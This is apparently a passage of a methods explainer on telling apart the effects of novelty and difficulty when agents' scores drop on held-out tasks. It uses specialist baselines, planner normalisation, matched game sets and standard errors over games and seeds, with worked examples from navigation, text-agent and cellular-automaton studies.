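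## Separating novelty from difficulty in the scores

Suppose a tester builds such an office program and Astra scores lower on it than on ARC's coloured grids. Astra may cope badly with unfamiliar tasks, or the office tasks may be harder, so that even an agent with months of practice on them would score lower. Kirk and colleagues point out that easier test tasks can also hide a failure to generalise. To interpret a drop in the score, the tester needs to know how well an agent already familiar with the same held-out tasks would do on them.

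### Comparing the agent with a specialist

In an invented example, an agent scores 80 on its training tasks and 50 on held-out ones. The tester then trains a specialist on the held-out kind of task, and it scores 55 there. Most of the 30-point drop would have occurred even with practice:

$$\underbrace{80-50}_{\text{drop}} \;=\; \underbrace{(80-55)}_{\text{difficulty}} \;+\; \underbrace{(55-50)}_{\text{novelty}} \;=\; 25 + 5.$$

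A developer who saw only the scores of 80 and 50 might spend months trying to make the agent handle new tasks better, even though matching the specialist would gain only 5 points.

The calculation assumes that both agents had the same algorithm, network, number of training steps, number of different training tasks and amount of tuning. If the specialist had a tenth of the training, it might score only 40, and novelty would then appear to have helped the agent by 10 points. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for image and text classifiers, describes the same comparison but doesn't use it for any of its datasets, because none has enough data from the test conditions to train a specialist fairly. A tester with a level generator can produce as many levels as the specialist needs, but a tester with only ten handmade games can't.

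The tester must also score both agents in the same way. If the tester scores the specialist on the exact levels it practised, and the other agent has never seen them, the difference in scores includes the effect of memorisation. This effect was considerable in CoinRun when agents had few training levels. The tester should instead score each agent on new levels of the kind it trained on.

A specialist may also benefit from a regularity that no other agent could know about. For example, if the key in every held-out DoorKey level lies beside the door, the specialist can learn to go straight there. *WOODS* (2022), a set of tests on time series, warns that a specialist's score can be unattainable for reasons like this, and so exaggerate how much novelty lowers scores. *WILDS* and *WOODS* prefer to compare with a model trained on a mixture of the two kinds of data. This model may understate what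 is possible on the test data, since it has to learn both kinds at once, but it shows whether one model can handle both.

### Swapping the training and test sets

A tester who has trained a specialist can also test it on the original training tasks. Suppose the specialist in the example scores 74 there:

| Trained on | Score on the original training tasks | Score on the held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
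| the original training tasks | 80 | 50 |
| the held-out tasks | 74 | 55 |

The first agent loses 30 points when it moves from the original tasks to the held-out ones, while the specialist gains 19 when it moves the other way. Both agents move to unfamiliar tasks, but the first moves to harder tasks and the specialist to easier ones. Averaging the two changes therefore cancels the effect of difficulty and leaves a loss of (30 − 19) ÷ 2 = 5.5 points from novelty. This equals the average of the novelty losses on the two sets of tasks, which are 5 points on the held-out tasks and 6 on the original ones. The average is a fair summary only when the two losses are similar, and transfer is often much better in one direction than the other.

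Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Specialization*, provide a real case. They trained simulated robots to reach a goal using a laser scanner, on maps from one of four generators. "Sparse" maps have scattered obstacles, "graph" maps have irregular passages, and "tile" maps combine open areas, corridors and loose obstacles. Each robot trained for 100 million steps, and the table gives its success rate in per cent on 1,000 test maps of each kind, averaged over three seeds:

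| Trained on | Sparse | Maze | Graph | Tile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sparse maps | 99.5 | 3.3 | 49.6 | 50.5 |
| mazes | 84.6 | 75.1 | 65.5 | 41.9 |
| graph maps | 93.6 | 50.9 | 96.9 | 80.4 |
| tile maps | 98.7 | 58.9 | 93.5 | 93.4 |
| all four kinds | 99.1 | 76.7 | 97.0 | 93.2 |

The success rate of a robot trained on sparse maps drops from 99.5% on those maps to 3.3% in mazes. A robot trained in mazes manages 75.1% there, so about 24 points of the drop reflect difficulty and 72 reflect novelty. The maze-trained robot's success rate rises to 84.6% on sparse maps, but this is still about 15 points below the sparse specialist's 99.5% because it lacks practice on open maps. A tester who compared only the maze-trained robot's own two scores would miss this shortfall and conclude that it generalises perfectly. Jestel and colleagues show one sign of the lack of practice: the robot circles the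 goal instead of stopping there.

In the mixture comparison (last row), training on all four kinds gives 76.7% in mazes, slightly above the maze specialist, with about a quarter of the maze practice. The difference may be due to chance, but it shows that a specialist's score isn't an upper limit.

### Agents that start with some ability

For a language model, the score before any reinforcement learning is useful as a third comparison. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one of five text environments at a time and tested it on all five. SearchQA asks factual questions that the model answers with a search engine. The agent trained on WebShop scored 86.5 there and much less in two other environments:

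| Environment | Before training | After training on WebShop | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | 31.2 | 33.3 | 46.1 |
| ALFWorld | 26.6 | 24.1 | 92.0 |

The WebShop agent's score drops from 86.5 by similar amounts in SearchQA (53 points) and ALFWorld (62 points), but for very different reasons. In SearchQA even the specialist does badly, so about 40 points of the drop reflect difficulty and 13 reflect novelty. In ALFWorld the specialist scores higher than the WebShop agent does on WebShop, so novelty accounts for the entire drop. Comparison with the starting scores shows that training on WebShop barely changed the model's ability in either environment.

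The 13 points are more reliable than the 40 for SearchQA, because the specialist and the WebShop agent answered the same questions under the same scoring rule. The 40 points come from comparing scores on WebShop, which gives partial credit, with scores on SearchQA, which doesn't, so they reflect the scoring rule as well as difficulty.

A task can also be new to an agent because it is harder than the ones it has practised. An agent that has only practised short tasks, for example, has never had to keep track of a long one. Xi and colleagues split each environment's tasks into easy and hard and found good transfer between them. In WebShop, the 7B model trained on easy tasks scored 77.5 on hard ones, compared with 81.4 for one trained on hard tasks. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports much weaker transfer, which shrinks as the gap in difficulty between training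 and test data grows. A specialist has practised tasks as hard as the held-out ones, so comparing an agent with a specialist counts the agent's lack of such practice as novelty. This is reasonable if the tester wants to know how much training on the right tasks would help, but it doesn't show whether the agent lacked practice with hard tasks in general or with this kind of task.

### Changing only the rule in TAPE

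Scores are easier to interpret when only one factor varies. *TAPE* (Pan, 2026) does this with cellular automata. The agent sees a row of 32 cells, each 0 or 1, and flips one cell per step. A hidden rule then updates every cell based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules. The agent succeeds if all the cells are 0 at some point within 32 steps. The rule stays the same during an episode, and the test rules never appear in training. The observation format, actions and goal are the same for every rule.

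Pan trained each of seven methods with 20 random seeds. The success rate of DQN, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action, fell from 0.073 on training rules to 0.048 on test rules. The success rates of the other six methods fell by similar amounts.

Pan attributes the drop mainly to the change of rule. But rules also differ in how hard they are to control, and the way Pan chose the test rules affected their difficulty. To get a diverse set, Pan used a program that described each rule by how its patterns behave and repeatedly picked the rule most different from those already chosen. Of the 30 test rules, 22 turned out to be chaotic, meaning that the cells keep changing irregularly.

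Another of Pan's experiments shows how much the rule affects success even when it isn't new. Agents trained and tested on the same single rule succeeded in every episode on rule 0, which turns all cells to 0 whatever the agent does, and did almost as well on rule 4. They never succeeded on either of the chaotic rules Pan tried, or on two rules that produce repeating patterns. These agents are close to specialists, so novelty can't explain their failures.

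The mix of rules could account for the whole drop in DQN's score. Suppose an agent never succeeds on chaotic rules and succeeds in 18% of episodes on all other rules, whether or not it trained on them. With 8 non-chaotic rules out of 30, its test score is 0.18 × 8/30 = 0.048. If 40.5% of the training rules are non-chaotic, its training score is 0.18 × 0.405 = 0.073. These match DQN's two scores, so the drop could occur without any effect of novelty if chaotic rules make up about 60% of the training set and 73% of the test set.

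Novelty may still have had an effect. A model trained to predict the next row made larger errors on test rules (0.15) than on training rules (0.12), although chaotic rules may be harder to predict even after practice. Comparing old and new rules of the same type would separate novelty from difficulty better than the overall averages do, but type is only a rough guide to difficulty. Rule 4, for example, belongs to the same type as the two non-chaotic rules on which the single-rule agents failed.

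### Scores relative to a planner

Pan also measured how well a program does when it is told the rule. At each step, this planner generates 512 random sequences of eight flips, works out where each one leads, and makes the first flip of the best sequence. It succeeds in 18.7% of episodes. Pan uses this figure to rescale a success rate *p*:

$$\text{ON}(p) = 100 \times \frac{p}{0.187}.$$

DQN's normalised score is 39 on the training rules and 26 on the test rules. Normalising helps a reader judge low success rates, since 4.8% is about a quarter of what the planner achieves, even though it looks like complete failure. It doesn't remove the effect of difficulty from the drop, because both scores are divided by the same number, so DQN loses 34% of its score with or without normalisation.

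Pan could measure the difference in difficulty by scoring the planner separately on the training and test sets. The planner is always told the rule, so no rule is new to it, and any difference between its two scores must come from difficulty or chance. Pan recommends measuring the planner again whenever the mix of rules changes, and that advice applies to these two sets as well. In a small check on the test rules, the planner succeeded in 2 of 30 episodes (6.7%) and failed on all 22 chaotic rules. This suggests that the test rules are harder than the mix that produced the 18.7% score, but the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 22%, so the check is inconclusive.

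A normalised score can exceed 100 because the planner knows the rule but doesn't always find the best moves. There are 32<sup>8</sup>, or about 1.1 trillion, sequences of eight flips, and the planner tries 512 of them and never looks more than eight steps ahead. Pan tested a method that starts without knowing the rule, keeps a list of candidate rules, and reduces the probability of those that don't fit what it observes. It chooses flips partly for what they will reveal. Its success rate was 0.273 on training rules and 0.202 on test rules, where its normalised score was 108. On a shorter row of 16 cells, agents trained with PEARL on one chaotic rule at a time succeeded in about 95% of episodes, compared with 5% to 10% for the planner on the same rules.

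Varying the list of candidate rules provides another control. If the list contains all 256 rules, no test rule is new to the method, so a drop in score must again reflect difficulty. If it contains only the training rules, novelty also affects the score. Pan ran both versions, but the published scores aren't labelled by version.

### Matching new games to old ones

A tester can also try to make the new tasks as difficult as the old ones before testing anyone. Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026), in *Continual-ARC*, needed unseen games in the style of ARC-AGI-3 to check results on the 25 public ones. AI agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 28 candidates. On the first 22, the model Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 19% of the levels, compared with 28% on the public games. The researchers made eight games that Kimi had failed completely easier, with smaller boards, fewer pieces or shorter first levels, and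 left the rules unchanged. They then selected 25 games to match the public ones. The results, as percentages of levels solved, were:

| Model | New games | Public games | Part in the selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 28 | 28 | used to match the games |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, run again on its developer's own servers | 27 | 33 | none |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 43 | 40 | none |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100 | 100 | ceiling check on all 28 candidates |

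The exact match in the first row is weak evidence, because Lenton and colleagues chose the games to produce it. Luck in a few attempts made some games look easier or harder than they are, and the match partly reflects that luck. The same happened with a set of grid puzzles they matched using Kimi. In the matching run, Kimi solved 45% of the puzzles in one half of the set and 18% in the other. On fresh examples of the same puzzles, it solved 38% and 26%.

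The two checks on the games are more informative. Kimi, run on its developer's servers, did slightly worse on the new games, while GLM did slightly better. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. Claude solved every game, so its results can't show any difference in difficulty.

No person has played the new games. This matters partly because the public games may have been in a language model's training data. If Kimi had seen them there, equal scores would mean that the new games are easier than the public ones were when they first appeared. People who have never seen either set would give a cleaner comparison. The sets may also differ in other ways despite their equal averages. Players use only clicks in 15 of the new games but in 8 of the public ones, so an agent that is bad at clicking would find the new set harder. The equal scores also come from models that could ask for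 demonstrations. Kimi solved nearly all of its levels in the public games after watching a solution to another level of the same game, so the two sets may differ in difficulty for an agent that has to work out the rules alone.

For their main results, Lenton and colleagues rely less on the match. They compare each agent with a copy whose memory they wipe before every level. Both play the same held-out games, so if those games are unusually hard, they are hard for both.

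### Why the games are the sample

Even with this control, results from the ten held-out games are very uncertain. Lenton and colleagues estimate that an agent that has learned nothing useful could appear to save anywhere from −14% to 12% of its costs relative to the wiped copy.

If a tester wants to draw conclusions about new games in general, the games are the sample. Playing one game a thousand times gives a precise score for that game but no information about the next one. Suppose an agent's true success rate varies between games with a standard deviation of 0.3. With ten games, the standard error of its average is

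$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 0.095,$$

even if the tester knows the success rate on each game exactly. An average of 0.50 then has a 95% interval of about 0.29 to 0.71. A tester who treated 1,000 episodes from these ten games as 1,000 independent results would calculate a standard error of 0.016, which is six times too small.

With *G* games and *m* episodes of each, the standard error is √(σ<sub>b</sub>²/*G* + σ<sub>w</sub>²/(*Gm*)), where σ<sub>b</sub> is the standard deviation between games and σ<sub>w</sub> is the standard deviation of results within a game. For an average success rate of 0.5 and σ<sub>b</sub> = 0.3, σ<sub>w</sub> is 0.4. The same 1,000 episodes can then give very different precision:

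| Games | Episodes per game | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.096 |
| 40 | 25 | 0.049 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.033 |

Adding more games is therefore usually more useful than adding more episodes. The exception is when the agent will only ever play these ten games. Only the number of episodes matters then, because the test already covers all of the agent's intended use.

Comparing two agents on the same games usually gives a more precise result, because a hard game lowers both scores. The tester calculates the difference on each game and then the standard error of those differences. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.1, ten games give a standard error of 0.032. This is another advantage of using a specialist, since it can play the same games as the agent. The drop from training to test compares different games, so chance differences between the two sets add to its error.

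### Several seeds, splits and task types

Retraining the same agent with another seed can also change the score. For Jestel and colleagues' maze-trained robots, the average success rate over the four kinds of map was 66.8%, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points between seeds. With only three seeds, the 95% margin of error is about 9 points. If the standard deviation stayed the same, 20 seeds would reduce the margin to less than 2 points.

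More seeds don't make up for a small or unusual set of test tasks. Pan's 95% interval for DQN on the test rules is narrow, at 0.046 to 0.050, but it covers only the variation between training runs. If success rates varied between rules with a standard deviation of 0.15, the average over 30 randomly chosen rules would have a standard error of 0.027, about as large as the drop.

Repeating the experiment with different splits shows how much the choice of test tasks matters. Pan tried five splits, three random and two chosen for diversity, and plotted the test scores for each. A reader would also need the training scores for each split to see whether the drop from training to test scores persists. When there are many tasks, random splits also tend to make the training and test sets about equally difficult. *WILDS* therefore accepts the ordinary comparison between training and test scores for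 photographs from camera traps, where the training set includes over 200 cameras. With 30 rules, it is safer to divide each type of rule at random so that both sets have the same mix. The splits share many of their tasks, so the results from five splits are not independent.

Chen and colleagues built a test set with equal numbers of mathematics problems from five levels of difficulty, so easy problems can't dominate the average. Even with a balanced split, scores by type are useful because an average can hide a type on which the agent always fails. They also let a reader calculate an average for a different use, such as one where chaotic rules are rare. Separate scores can also reveal mistakes. One row in the results of Xi and colleagues gives 97.7 on ALFWorld's easy tasks, 97.2 on its hard ones and 92.0 on all of them, but the overall score should lie between the other two.

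### What a report should contain

A reader can judge a claim about novelty only if the tester publishes enough to check the other explanations:

| What to report | What a reader can check |
|---|---|
| how the tester chose the held-out tasks, and how many of each type are in the training and test sets | whether a different mix of tasks could explain the drop |
| scores on both sets, by type and preferably by task | whether the drop occurs within each type or comes from a few tasks |
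| the score of a specialist, an agent trained on a mixture, the starting model or a planner on the same held-out tasks, with its training or search budget | how much of the drop would remain without novelty |
| the number of tasks, splits and training runs, and which of these the error margins cover | whether the result is likely to hold for other tasks and training runs |
| how many versions of the agent the tester tried, and how they chose the one they report | whether the score benefits from selection |
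| the number of attempts, and what the agent could remember or look up | whether the agents in a comparison had the same chances |

In the invented example, the report might state that the agent averaged 50 on 40 held-out games and that a specialist with equal training averaged 55 on them. If the per-game differences between their scores have a standard deviation of 18 points, the 95% interval for the drop due to novelty is about −1 to 11 points. A reader could conclude that difficulty caused most of the drop from 80 and that novelty may have caused none of it. If the tester can't train a specialist, the report can still give the agent's scores and the mix of tasks, but it should describe the 30-point drop as the combined effect of difficulty and novelty.
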